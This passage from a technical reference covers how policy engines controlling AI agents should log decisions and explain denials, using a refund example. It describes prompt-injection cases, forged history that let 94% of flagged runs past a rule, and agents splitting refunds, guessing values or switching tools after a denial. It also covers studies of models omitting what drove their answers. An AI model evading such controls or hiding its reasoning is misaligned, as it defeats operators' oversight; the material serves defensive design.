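This is a good reason to filter what people read, but a weaker reason to record less, because a filter can't recover an entry that the engine never wrote. Manetu's engine produces both a summary of how each policy voted and a detailed trace. The guide advises readers to find the unexpected vote in the summary first, then request the trace for that policy alone.

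A filter also has to pick out the right entries. Open Policy Agent's *package lineage* includes a filter that keeps only failures and their context, but in OPA's traces "fail" usually means that a test came out false, which is normal for most rules on most requests. Reason codes allow a more useful order for a reader looking for faults, with errors first, then rules that a merge removed, then rules that the engine did not reach. The display can reduce the rest to a count.

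The same approach saves storage. At 60 bytes per rule, a full list of 500 rules would take 30,000 bytes per decision, or 540 GB over 90 days at the shop's volume. The engine could instead name only the three rules that matched and the one that failed, and record that 431 were false and 65 out of scope. The counts should add up to the number of rules in the stored policy version, so a total of 499 would mean one rule has no recorded reason code.

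## Recording which conditions held

A reason code such as `false` or `error` describes a whole rule, but a rule can test several things. Rule 2, for example, tests both the amount and the approval. To check its result, a reader needs to know which values the engine compared. For each condition, the trace should therefore record the field tested, the operator, the expected value, the value seen, the source of that value, and the result.

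| Rule | Field | Operator | Expected value | Value seen | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tool | not in | permitted tools | refund tool | tool call | false |
| 2 | amount | > | 500 | 640 | tool call | true |
| 2 | approval | = | none | none | approval queue | true |
| 3 | fraud score | ≥ | 0.8 | 0.83 | classifier | true |
| 4 | region | in | sanctions list | missing | customer database | unknown |
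| 5 | amount | ≤ | 1,000 | 640 | tool call | true |
| 5 | order status | = | delivered | delivered | order database | true |

The source of each value matters because some sources are more trustworthy than others. The model wrote the amount, possibly influenced by something in the customer's e-mail, while the order status came from the shop's own database. If the agent had also supplied the status, rule 5 would have matched using only values from the agent, and an entry that didn't record sources would look the same in both cases.

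The expected value can change too. If rule 2 takes its limit from a settings file, the entry should contain the number the engine used, 500, not just the name of the setting. For rule 4, recording the version of the sanctions list is enough.

The log should also record each value's type. Microsoft's draft for Agent OS leaves the result of comparing text with a number up to each implementation. If the amount arrives as the text "640", one implementation may treat it as greater than 500 and another may not. If the log prints both the text and the number as 640, a reader can't tell that the type caused the difference.

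Staff could work out much of this later from the stored policy and the context snapshot, but they might not be able to recover the sources. The seven entries are worth storing because people can read them directly, and at about 150 bytes each they would add only 19 GB over 90 days at the shop's volume.

Neither of Microsoft's two audit formats has a field for the results of individual conditions, but the fuller one has a general `data` field that could hold them. Each Agent OS rule contains exactly one condition, so to write rule 2, the shop's own software would have to combine the amount and the approval into a single field, such as `unapproved_over_limit`. The snapshot might then contain only "true", so the shop's software should log both original values.

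### What HashiCorp's Sentinel records

Sentinel, a policy engine from the software company HashiCorp, already records part of such an entry. HashiCorp's *Traces* describes a policy that passes only during working hours on weekdays. The policy defines two named tests, `is_weekday` and `is_open_hours`, and a third, `main`, that requires both. (Sentinel calls all three "rules", although the first two are closer to what this reference calls conditions.) When the day is Sunday and the hour is 14, the trace shows that `is_open_hours` was true, `is_weekday` was false and `main` was false.

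In the JSON version of the trace, which other software can read, each test has a name, an optional description, a value and a position in the policy file. A reader with the right version of the file can use the position to find the operator and the expected value. The entry has no field for inputs such as "Sunday" or 14, so the reader has to find them elsewhere.

Policy authors can record inputs in the trace by writing a test that returns data instead of true or false. In another of HashiCorp's examples, a weather policy returns a list of the days that failed, each with its weather. The shop's refund limit test could similarly return the order number and the amount. Sentinel may shorten long lists in the version it prints for people, so operators should store the JSON.

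The trace covers only named tests, so its detail also depends on how the author divides up the policy. If the author had put the whole working-hours policy into `main`, the trace would show a single "false", without indicating whether the day or the hour was wrong.

Sentinel's trace also omits any test that did not need to run. If `main` required only one of the two tests to pass, `is_open_hours` would determine the result and the trace would omit `is_weekday`. A complete record would list `is_weekday` as `not_reached`.

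### Missing values

For the 450-euro refund in the previous section, rule 4 was the only deny rule that might have applied, and the customer's region was missing. The outcome therefore depends on how the engine treats a missing value.

| Engine | Rule 4's condition | Refund | Sign that the sanctions check did not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent OS | false | allowed | none in the result |
| Cedar | error | allowed | rule 4 appears among the errors |
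| Sentinel | undefined | denied | the engine can report where the missing value arose |

The Agent OS draft requires a condition on a missing field to be false and not cause an error. Rule 4 therefore gives the same result for this customer as for one whose region is known and permitted. Someone might notice the missing region in the snapshot, but nothing in the result would prompt them to look there.

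Sentinel has a third truth value, `undefined`, for cases like this. According to HashiCorp's *Language*, almost any operation on an undefined value gives another undefined value. If the shop's Sentinel policy requires the region to be off the sanctions list, the whole policy evaluates to undefined, and Sentinel treats that as a failure. Sentinel also records where in the policy the undefined value first arose, and the error message includes that position.

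The order of the conditions can still hide a missing value in Sentinel. Suppose the refund is for 1,200 euros, the customer's region is missing from the database, and the policy tests the amount before the region. The amount fails, so Sentinel returns false without testing the region. If the policy tests the region first, the result is `undefined` according to HashiCorp's truth table, even though the amount alone is enough to fail the request. The shop blocks the refund either way, but only the `undefined` result shows that the region is missing.

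Agent OS has a more serious problem with prohibitions that use "not equal". Suppose the shop serves only the European Union and replaces rule 4 with a rule that denies a refund if `customer_region ne "EU"`. If the region is missing, the denial silently fails to apply, because the draft makes every condition on a missing field false, including the opposite test, `customer_region eq "EU"`. A reader would expect the rule to match, since a missing region is not equal to "EU".

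The draft's requirement to deny an action after an error does not help, because no error has occurred. The draft also does not define an operator that tests whether a field exists. The shop can avoid the problem by having its enforcement point set the missing field to an explicit value such as "missing", so that the "not equal" rule matches. With the original rule 4, the shop would still need to add "missing" to the rule's list or write a separate rule that denies it.

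A default value can be just as misleading. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank support that had a sound authorisation check for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services were added later and never called it. Microsoft added a Rego rule that tests the `risk_tier` field in every service. On 72 test prompts, the rule cut the rate of improper access from 8% to 0%, while a more defensive prompt cut it only to 6%.

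However, the published rule treats a missing `risk_tier` as "standard", which is not one of the sensitive tiers. If the bank added another service that omitted the field, the rule would not apply to its records, much as the earlier check had not applied to the loans. A condition entry would show "standard" as the value seen, so the entry's source has to indicate that the value was a default.

Some missing values cause runtime errors. According to Microsoft, if the setting that locates the tool's name in ACS points to a field that does not exist, the engine denies the call and reports the error.

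The trace should record the result "unknown" separately from how the engine treated it, for example "unknown; treated as false". Where possible, it should also record why the result is unknown, because a region the customer never stated needs a different remedy from a database timeout.

### Conditions on earlier events

Some conditions depend on what the agent has already done. For example, an operator might forbid an agent from sending external e-mail after it reads a confidential file. If the log entry for a blocked e-mail records only `confidential_file_read = true`, staff have to search the session to find out which file the agent read. The entry should also point to the event that made the condition true.

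*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called FORGE, which stores messages, tool calls and results as numbered events in a graph and links each event to the earlier ones it may depend on. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document. The document (event 3) contains a planted instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads a sensitive file (event 5) and then tries to e-mail someone outside the organisation (event 6).

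FORGE's rule blocks an external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. With pointers, the condition entries for the e-mail would look like this:

| Condition | Result | Events that made it true |
|---|---|---|
| the message goes outside the organisation | true | 6 |
| untrusted input may have influenced it | true | 6 depends on 3 |
| it may carry sensitive data | true | 6 depends on 5 |

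The rules are recursive, so the labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" pass from each event to everything that depends on it. In a longer session, the path from the file to the e-mail may run through several messages, and the entry should list every step.

A link in this graph shows only possible influence. FORGE connects each message the model writes to every message in the history it received, whether or not the model used them. Palumbo and colleagues accept the extra links, which may cause unnecessary blocking, because a missing link could let a leak through. The trace therefore shows that the agent had read the sensitive file before writing the e-mail, but not that the e-mail contained the file's contents.

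Unnecessary blocking can keep agents from completing ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with planted instructions, a more detailed FORGE policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed in runs without attacks from 83.7% to 62.5%. Operators who use such rules should expect many questions about why an agent stopped.

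When a condition requires that something has *not* happened, there is no event to cite as evidence. If a rule requires an approval and FORGE finds none, it treats the approval as absent, so an approval that was logged late would look the same as one that was refused. To prevent this, FORGE numbers each update to the graph and makes the policy engine wait until it has received every event the action depends on. An operator who stores the update number with the decision can later show how much of the history the engine had when it found no approval.

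With ACS, Microsoft expects the host to track where data came from and supply labels for it in the snapshot. A rule can test a label such as "confidential", but the label does not identify the file, so the host should also add the event's identifier.

The shop also needs a history condition to stop an agent from splitting a refund to get around rule 2. If the shop changes the rule to add up all refunds on the same order, a second payment of 320 euros brings the total to 640, and the engine denies it. The entry should list both payments, because staff could not tell from the total alone whether the engine had counted a failed payment or one from another order.

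The result can also depend on time. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026) tested a rule that lets an agent export data only if the person concerned has consented within the past 24 hours. The export passed when the consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old. After the person renewed the consent, an identical export passed. A condition entry for such a rule therefore needs the length of the window, the time of the action, and the identifier and time of the consent the engine used.

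Kekatos and colleagues had to write the logs for this test themselves, because none of the three public collections of agent runs they examined contained real timestamps. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 in the second collection and 2 of 571 in the third. Because so few approvals were recorded, five general rules of the form "this risky action needs earlier approval" could test only the type of action. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

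Adding an approval field to the log would not have been enough, because each AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, who never gets a chance to approve anything. In a different set of customer-service runs, where the user could reply, the user gave permission before the agent made a change in 52.5% of runs. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, a session identifier and the state before and after the action.

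Their most useful finding for anyone designing pointers is that forged history can defeat a rule that relies on it. They tested a rule that flags a bank transfer unless the payee's account number has appeared earlier in a structured field, such as "recipient". Compared with flagging transfers by type alone, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. When they then planted one line containing the attacker's account number, formatted like a directory entry, 94% of the flagged runs got past the rule.

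The remedy was to accept an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. This stopped all the planted lines tested, without changing detection or false alarms. It would not stop an attacker who could forge a lookup or had taken over the tool. Still, a pointer to the lookup and its reply is much better evidence than a pointer to any text that contains the number, so the shop should record the lookup pointer for the account that receives each refund.

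### Conditions that a model judges

Rule 3 compares the fraud score with 0.8, which gives the same result every time for a given score. But the score comes from a classifier, which may return a different number if the shop runs it again. Rule 3 is therefore a model-judged condition, meaning that its truth depends on the output of a classifier or language model.

Operators use such conditions when no ordinary field contains the answer. Microsoft's bank-support agent also faced people who claimed authority they could not prove and pressed it to act. No field separated these requests from legitimate ones, so Microsoft used a classifier. In 120 test cases, the agent no longer gave in to improper requests, but it still mishandled 27% of the legitimate ones. A stricter prompt also stopped the agent from giving in, but the agent then mishandled 47% of the legitimate requests. With error rates like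 these, staff will need to review individual judgements.

Suppose someone at the shop reruns the classifier on the 640-euro refund and gets 0.78 instead of 0.83. Rule 3 no longer matches, but Rule 2 still denies the refund. The advice to the customer changes, because a manager's approval would now be enough. If a manager had already approved the refund, the decision would change from deny to allow. The shop therefore has to store the original score and use it in any replay.

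Storing only "true" is not enough either, since scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both produce it and the difference between them is lost. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this loss in FORGE, whose rules work only with true and false. They suggest that a future version could carry the model's uncertainty through to the decision.

If a language model produces the score, the record needs several more items:

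| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | `fraud-judge`, 12 November release | A supplier may change the model behind an unchanged name. |
| Instructions and policy text | the shop's definition of a suspicious claim | A change in wording changes the test, even if rule 3 stays the same. |
| Material judged | the complaint and the order history | The score cannot be checked without it. |
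| Settings | temperature, which controls randomness | Different settings can produce different scores. |
| Score | 0.83 | A rerun may not reproduce it. |
| Operator and threshold | ≥ 0.8 | The shop may change the threshold later. |

The instructions need particular care because they are part of the policy, whatever file they are in. If the shop keeps them outside the policy bundle, someone can change what rule 3 means without changing the revision number.

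The Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* guarantees the same verdict only if the classifiers and other models return the same outputs, so an exact replay requires those outputs. According to the specification, the default logs name each model that ran but omit its output to protect private data. However, a policy can attach an "evidence" object to its verdict, and ACS passes this object on to the logs. The shop could use it to record the score, the threshold and the model version, none of which reveals much about the customer.

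In *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a language model follows a customer-service conversation through a chart of required steps. At each step, it judges whether a written condition has been met and cites its evidence. It may count a fact about eligibility only if a tool result confirms it, but it may take the customer's choices and consent from the customer's messages. With this system, the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged across three sets of test tasks.

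These citations are useful in a trace because a person or program can look them up. If the model counts the order as delivered but cites a tool result showing "in transit", the mistake is obvious.

### The model's written reasons

Citations show what the model referred to, but they may not show what determined its judgement. Suppose the shop replaces its classifier with a language model that returns 0.83 and the sentence "This customer has made three claims this month." If staff log that sentence as the reason rule 3 matched, the log may be wrong, because the three claims may not have determined the score.

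For a fixed comparison such as 640 > 500, the condition entry contains the whole computation. A language model's score comes from a very large calculation that a reader cannot see in the entry, and the accompanying sentence is more output from the same model. The sentence cannot have influenced the score if the model wrote it afterwards. If the model wrote it first, it may have contributed, but so may anything else in the material, such as the customer's name.

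Experiments show that models often leave out of their written reasoning what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account is no more likely to be faithful.

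The same concern applies to models that act as judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a way to measure it. A model compares two responses, one labelled as written by a human and the other by a language model. The researchers then swap the labels and count how often the verdict changes and how often the model's justification mentions the labels. If the verdicts change but the justifications rarely mention the labels, readers cannot rely on the justifications to learn what influenced the verdicts. The shop could run a similar test by changing customers' names.

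A model's written reasoning can guide its answer or only describe an answer it has already reached. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies this problem in judging models, cites research on when each happens. A reader cannot easily tell from a single log entry which has happened.

The 25% and 39% figures come from testing models released in early 2025 on exam-style questions with planted hints, so they do not give an error rate for a fraud judge in late 2026. Faithfulness scores also vary with the classifier used to detect an acknowledgement, according to a 2026 study cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). The same paper cites a 2025 post in which the evaluation group METR argues that a model's reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful".

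METR's point is a good reason to keep the sentence about the three claims. The shop should store that sentence in a field such as `model_statement`, apart from the results the engine computed, and compare it with the order history. If the customer has made only one claim, the model has made a factual error, and a person should review the score.

If the customer has made three claims, the sentence is true, but something else may have raised the score. Staff can check this by changing the number of claims to one and running the model again. They should run each version several times, because the score could fall from 0.83 to 0.78 even if the input doesn't change.

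## Writing an explanation from the trace

The record of the 640-euro refund now holds the result of every rule, the values the engine compared and the source of each value. Few people who ask about the refund want to read all of it, so someone has to select the entries that answer the question and reword them.

### Six steps, worked for a manager

Suppose that a support employee forwards the refund to the manager who can approve it. Writing the manager's explanation takes six steps:

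1. Identify the reader and the question. The manager knows the business but not the policy engine, and wants to know what approving the refund will do.
2. Choose the contrast. The manager is comparing the denial with a paid refund, so the explanation has to cover everything that still stands in the way of the payment. It can leave out rule 1, which is no obstacle.
3. Select the deciding rules and the conditions that someone can change. Rules 2 and 3 decided the outcome. The shop owes the customer the full amount, so the only smallest set of changes left is an approval together with a fraud score below 0.8. Then check for rules that the engine could not evaluate, such as rule 4, because they may matter on the next attempt.
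4. Add the rule's justification, if its author wrote one down. Suppose the note beside rule 2 gives the reason for the limit: the shop's insurer covers losses only up to 500 euros.
5. Word the answer for this reader, starting with whatever affects the reader's next move.
6. Link each claim to the entry that supports it, and delete any claim that has no support.

The result might be:

> Your approval alone will not release this refund of 640 euros. It needs approval because it is over 500 euros, which the policy's author set as the limit of our insurance. The fraud score of 0.83 also blocks it because the score has to be below 0.8. The customer's region is missing, so the sanctions check has not run.

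| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Approval alone will not release the refund. | replay with approval "granted": deny, rule 3 |
| The refund needs approval because it is over 500 euros. | rule 2: 640 > 500; approval = none |
| The limit matches the shop's insurance. | author's note beside rule 2 |
| The fraud score also blocks it. | rule 3: 0.83 ≥ 0.8 |
| The sanctions check has not run. | rule 4: region missing; result unknown |

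The original trace supports only three of these claims. The claim about approval comes from a replay, which the shop should store with its own identifier. The claim about insurance is only as reliable as the author's note, so the wording attributes it to the author.

### A true sentence that misleads

"This refund needs approval" is much shorter, and it is faithful because the entry for rule 2 supports every word. But it misleads in the same way as a first-match log that lists only rule 2. People tend to assume that the obstacle mentioned is the only one, so the manager approves the refund, and rule 3 then denies the next attempt.

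Replaying the request with the approval set to "granted" catches this mistake. If the engine still denies the request, the explanation also has to give the remaining reasons for the denial. Policy authors can automate this test by storing the suggested change with each message.

Software that exchanges reason codes can mislead in the same way. AuthZEN is an OpenID Foundation working group that standardises how enforcement points and policy engines communicate. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes how an engine can mark a denial as one that an approval process may be able to resolve. The draft's example uses the reason code `approval_required`. An engine could return that code for the 640-euro refund even though the fraud score also blocks it.

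The worst result would be moving the money, and the draft does prevent that, because an approval does not itself permit the action. The enforcement point has to submit the request again, and rule 3 would deny it. The manager would still have wasted time, and the customer would have waited for nothing.

McGuinness also separates missing authority from missing information. An approval process has to create missing authority, whereas a caller who has the missing information can supply it. A single reason code can't describe all three problems with the refund, which lacks an approval (authority) and a region (information) and has a fraud score that someone would have to reassess.

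### The same denial for three other readers

| Reader | Question | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engineer | Did the policy work as written? | Decision `d-4471`, revision `9c41e07`: deny, under "any deny wins". Rules 2 and 3 decided; neither was necessary. Rule 5 matched but lost. Rule 4 returned an error because `region` is missing from the customer database. |
| Customer | Why haven't I got my money? | We have not paid your refund of 640 euros for order 55172. Our automatic checks stopped the payment, and a member of staff will review it. You do not need to ask again. Your reference is d-4471. |
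| Refund agent | What should I do now? | The shop's policy denied this refund. This is not a technical fault. Do not repeat the request, change the amount or split the refund. Tell the customer that staff will review it, and give the reference d-4471. |

The engineer's version is close to the trace. It keeps the rule numbers and the revision because the engineer will look them up, and it omits the insurance limit because the engineer did not ask whether 500 euros was a sensible amount.

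The customer's version promises a review, which no trace can support. Rule 2 has the effect "deny", so nothing in the policy starts a review. The shop can promise one only if its support procedure provides for it, and the promise is false if nobody reviews denied refunds. The link for that claim should lead to the support procedure.

The agent's version is mostly instructions. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent whose call fails has to decide whether to retry it, change it or stop. Here the shop wants the agent to stop.

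### Fixed messages, templates and generated text

In the simplest method, the policy's author writes a fixed message for each rule. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in an access-control system for agents. In its example, Alice asks her agent to refund 1,500 dollars to Bob, but an attacker has planted a note to make the agent send the money to Eve. A language model classifies the proposed payment, and the engine applies a fixed list of rules to decide whether to allow it. The payment matches the rule against unjustified arguments, so the engine returns that rule's warning that the user did not specify this recipient. The agent can then pay Bob instead.

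Fixed messages suit that system because its engine stops at the first match and returns only one message. The shop's engine would return the messages for rules 2 and 3 together, and neither would indicate that the other obstacle exists. Writing a separate message for every combination of deny rules would take 15 messages for the shop's four rules and 1,023 for ten.

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from the trace, such as "The refund of {amount} euros is over the limit of {limit} euros, and nobody has approved it." If the shop raises the limit to 700 euros, the next explanation will show 700, while a fixed message will show 500 until somebody edits it. The shop can cover all 15 combinations with one template for each deny rule and one joining sentence, such as "Each of these is enough to block the refund."

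Templates handle only the questions their author expected, and the shop would need a separate set for each kind of reader and each language. A language model can combine the reasons more smoothly, adapt them to the reader and answer follow-up questions. But it can also invent a cause, leave out one of two obstacles, or turn "the sanctions check did not run" into "the customer passed the sanctions check".

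| | Fixed message | Template | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from this decision | no | yes | yes |
| Several deciding rules | unconnected sentences | a joining sentence | any combination |
| Follow-up questions | no | only expected ones | yes |
| Checking the wording | once, in advance | once for each pattern | every time |
| Likely fault | out of date | stiff or repetitive | an unsupported claim |

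The shop should use templates for messages to customers and agents, because the same few denials will come up every day and a mistake could cost money. Generated text is more useful to staff, whose questions vary more and who can check the trace if an answer seems odd.

If the shop does use a language model, it should give the model only the selected entries. The model does not need the customer's complaint to explain rules 2 and 3, and the complaint may contain planted instructions. The shop can also require an entry identifier after each sentence, have a program check the identifiers and numbers, and send the template if the check fails. This catches wrong figures and invented rules but not bad inferences. For example, the program would accept "Approval will release the refund (rule 2)" because it cites a real entry.

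### A narrator confined to a structured report

Vineis and colleagues tested whether a language model explains an agent's execution trace better when software first turns it into a structured report. They used 548 traces of agents answering questions. Most of the questions came from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and the rest from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. They ran each of their own two agents on 116 GAIA questions and 100 HotpotQA questions, and took the other 116 traces from TRAIL, a public collection.

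They compared three methods, all using the same small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite:

- In the full method, the model builds the report step by step while ordinary code checks its citations to the log. A "narrator", which is another call to the model, then writes the explanation from the report alone.
- In the one-prompt method, the model fills in the whole report at once, and the same narrator writes the explanation.
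- In direct prompting, the model reads the log and writes the explanation without a report.

| | Full method | One-prompt report | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to produce an output | 0 of 548 | 14 of 548 (2.6%) | 99 of 548 (18.1%) |
| Accuracy of the report, from 0 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.06 | no report |
| People agreed that the explanation had all the essentials | 94% | 48% | 73% |
| People agreed that it was good overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

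The difference between failure rates of 0 and 18.1% is less relevant to policy decisions than it looks. A failure meant that the model had produced no usable output after 20 attempts, so these rates don't count false outputs. The failure rate for direct prompting ranged from 1% to 34.5%, depending on the agent and the questions. Some logs, together with the instructions, exceeded 250,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and reached the limit of the free service the researchers used. The condition entries for the 640-euro refund take up only about a thousand bytes, which any current model can read easily.

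The quality ratings, which matter more, cover 89 explanations of 32 traces, which came from only 12 questions. On the 26 traces where the full method and direct prompting both had ratings, Vineis and colleagues compared them on faithfulness, completeness, language and overall quality. The full method was rated higher in 80 of the 104 comparisons, equal in 23 and lower in one.

People agreed that 73% of the explanations from direct prompting had all the essentials, but they rejected 46% as unfaithful to the log. A support employee at the shop could be misled by an unfaithful explanation, because it can read fluently and cover every step with no sign that one of them is wrong.

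Automatic rating did not solve this problem. A second language model and human evaluators both rated 23 of the directly prompted explanations. The model rated 83% of them good overall, while the human evaluators rated 22% good. The model did better when it could check explanations against the full method's report. Across all three methods, it then identified 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful.

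People judged 90% of the one-prompt explanations faithful to the report behind them, although the reports were mostly wrong by the researchers' strict measure. The report has to be right because a narrator that works only from it will repeat its errors. A policy engine has an advantage because it records its comparisons in the trace as it makes them, so no model has to reconstruct them from a log.

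Vineis and colleagues explained how agents behaved while answering questions, and none of their 548 traces came from a policy engine. They list the restriction to question answering and the small number of human ratings among their limitations. Their results are a good reason to build the record first and confine the narrator to it, but they do not show how often a model would misreport a denied refund. A model with only five rules to read might do well even with direct prompting.

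### What to withhold

An accurate reason can still harm the shop or the customer. It may reveal a confidential rule, such as the fraud threshold, or personal data, for example if the fraud score depends on claims by other people at the same address. It may also help someone get around a control. For example, a customer who learns of the 500-euro limit could split a larger refund to stay under it.

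*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) addresses this conflict with a system called Know. The paper deals with permissions that depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room, where users can hardly tell why they were refused. Know works out how a user could obtain access and uses cost functions to choose among the possibilities. Its answer is limited by a meta-policy, a set of rules about how much of the access policy the system may disclose. According to *Models for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, administrators can adjust the feedback for each user to match the threat that user seems to pose to the policy's contents. The shop could use such a meta-policy to show the fraud score to the manager but not to the customer.

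*EXTree* applies the same idea when it searches for changes that would get a request allowed. If any change on a route involves a hidden condition, it drops the whole route. This is the right choice for the refund. Both of the smallest sets of changes include a lower fraud score, so hiding the score leaves nothing to suggest to the customer. Removing only the hidden half of the first set would leave "get approval", the misleading advice from before.

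Explanations quickly become scarce as more conditions are hidden. On one artificial set of 1,000 policies, *EXTree* found a suggestion for every denied request when at least 80% of the conditions were visible. It found one for 53% of the requests at 50% visibility, for 13% at 40%, and for none at 30% or less. The suggestions also became harder to carry out, because the easier routes depended on hidden conditions. An operator who hides only a few conditions may lose fewer suggestions, but the refund example shows that hiding even one can rule them all out if every route depends on it.

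The choice of message can also reveal what the message leaves out. Suppose the shop mentions the manager's approval when only rule 2 blocks a refund, but uses the vague wording about automatic checks when rule 3 also blocks it. Two customers who compare messages could work out which of them the shop suspects of fraud. Sending the same text for every denied refund prevents this, but then customers who need only an approval learn less than they could.

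Keeping a numerical limit secret does little to protect it. Someone who could request refunds of any size up to 1,000 euros, and learned only whether each one succeeded, could find the limit to the nearest euro in ten attempts by halving the range each time. The shop would do better to restrict repeated attempts and add up all refunds on the same order.

Different readers need different reasons for a decision, so the engine's response needs a place for them. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale), the AuthZEN standard finalized in January 2026, requires a decision of true or false and allows an optional `context` object beside it. One example in the standard has separate `reason_admin` and `reason_user` fields. The administrator's reason names the policy that the request failed, while the user learns only that they have insufficient privileges and should contact an administrator.

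The two fields appear only in that example, which is not part of the standard's requirements. Gazitt and colleagues leave the format and meaning of `context` to each implementation. An operator who wants separate reasons therefore has to agree on the fields with the policy engine's supplier and check them again when changing suppliers.

The enforcement point also gets both reasons in the same response, so if it forwards the whole object to the agent, the agent receives the administrator's reason. The example has no field for a reason meant for the agent, but the shop could define one, such as `reason_agent`, and forward only that field.

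### What to tell the agent

Whatever the shop tells the agent may reach the customer. The agent could include it in a reply, either on its own or because of an instruction planted in an e-mail. The explanation given to the agent should therefore contain only what the shop would be willing to tell the customer directly.

Within that limit, giving a reason is useful because the agent may be able to fix the problem. An agent told that a call failed because the customer had not confirmed an exchange can ask for confirmation and try again, while one told only "denied" may repeat the same call.

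*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of denial message on simulated customer-service tasks. In one condition, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rules it had violated and a plain-language hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. Five Qwen models attempted 278 tasks in each condition.

| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
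|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The reasons clearly reduced pointless repetition. Their effect on task success is less certain, because chance could explain the gap of two percentage points (p = 0.13). Without any policy checks, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks, so the reasons may have reversed about half of the drop in task success that enforcement caused.

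Four of the models did better when denials came with reasons, by 2.2 to 5.8 points, while the largest did worse by 4.7. Sankar and colleagues doubt that the reasons caused that loss, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that the largest model solved only in the bare-denial condition, the matching run with reasons had no denials.

Ma and colleagues compared giving an agent the full reason for a denial, a generic "Tool call denied" message and no message at all, on 70 cases that included planted instructions. The agent completed 42 of the users' tasks with the full reason, 37 with the generic message and 35 with no message. In runs with a denial, the agent triggered another one 56% of the time with the full reason, 70% with the generic message and 77% with no message. Two attacks succeeded with no message and none succeeded under the other conditions. The results fall in the expected order, but a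 difference of five tasks with one model is weak evidence.

Part of the benefit may come from the interruption itself. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's proposed changes against a policy and returns specific criticism. On airline tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's success from 50% to 72% in a single trial. Sending back every change once without checking it left success at 50%, so the content of the criticism mattered for that model. But gpt-oss-120b gained as much from unconditional or random interruptions as from the real checks. An operator who wants to know whether reasons help should therefore compare denials that give reasons with bare denials, rather than with an uninterrupted agent.

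A reason can also come too late to help the agent. Kang and colleagues compared their PolicyGuide system, which points out the next required step before the agent replies, with an earlier system that blocks a forbidden call and then returns what is missing. Agents succeeded in all four attempts on 19% of telephone-support tasks without help, 20% with the earlier system and 61% with PolicyGuide. Many of those tasks require troubleshooting steps in a fixed order, and the agent may have skipped several by the time it proposes a forbidden call.

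However, advice does not replace enforcement. PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignored the advice and immediately repeated the call could make the change.

The reason to tell the agent little is that it may use an explanation to get round the rule. If it knows about the 500-euro limit, it may split the refund to stay under it. The missing region carries a different risk, because an agent that learns the region is missing may guess it. McGuinness forbids automated callers from inventing values that an approval form asks for. The shop should go further and accept the region only from its customer database.

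Suggested corrections deserve the most caution, since an agent can act on them at once. Sankar and colleagues also wrote software that searches for a small change that would make a denied call permissible under the policy. Argument values had caused 252 of the 1,613 denials. The software searched only those 252 and found a permitted change for 88. The search accepts only changes that preserve the user's intention, which would rule out a smaller refund. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown.

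Withholding the reason for a denial also carries a risk, because the agent may try another tool. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) reports that agents treat a failure with no stated reason like a technical fault, and that all nine models tested switched to an alternative tool less often after a stated denial than after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points. The word "policy" is therefore worth including in the message to the agent, even if the shop withholds everything else. Some models still switched after a stated denial, in up to 30% of runs, so the shop's rules have to cover every tool that can move money.

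An agent can receive the same feedback in the tool's result, in a note from the surrounding software or in a new user turn, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* found that this placement can also change what the agent does next. When the tool's result reported a temporary error, for which retrying makes sense, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. The shop should therefore test its wording in the position where the agent will receive it, and test it again when it changes models.

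## What the law requires of logs and of explanations

The shop can give its customer a vague message about "automatic checks" only if the law doesn't entitle the customer to more. Two European Union laws bear on this. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to the harm they could do, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data an organisation uses. Between them they impose separate duties to keep records and to explain decisions:

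| Duty | Who owes it | Whom it serves | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events (AI Act, Article 12) | provider | whoever monitors the system | high-risk AI systems |
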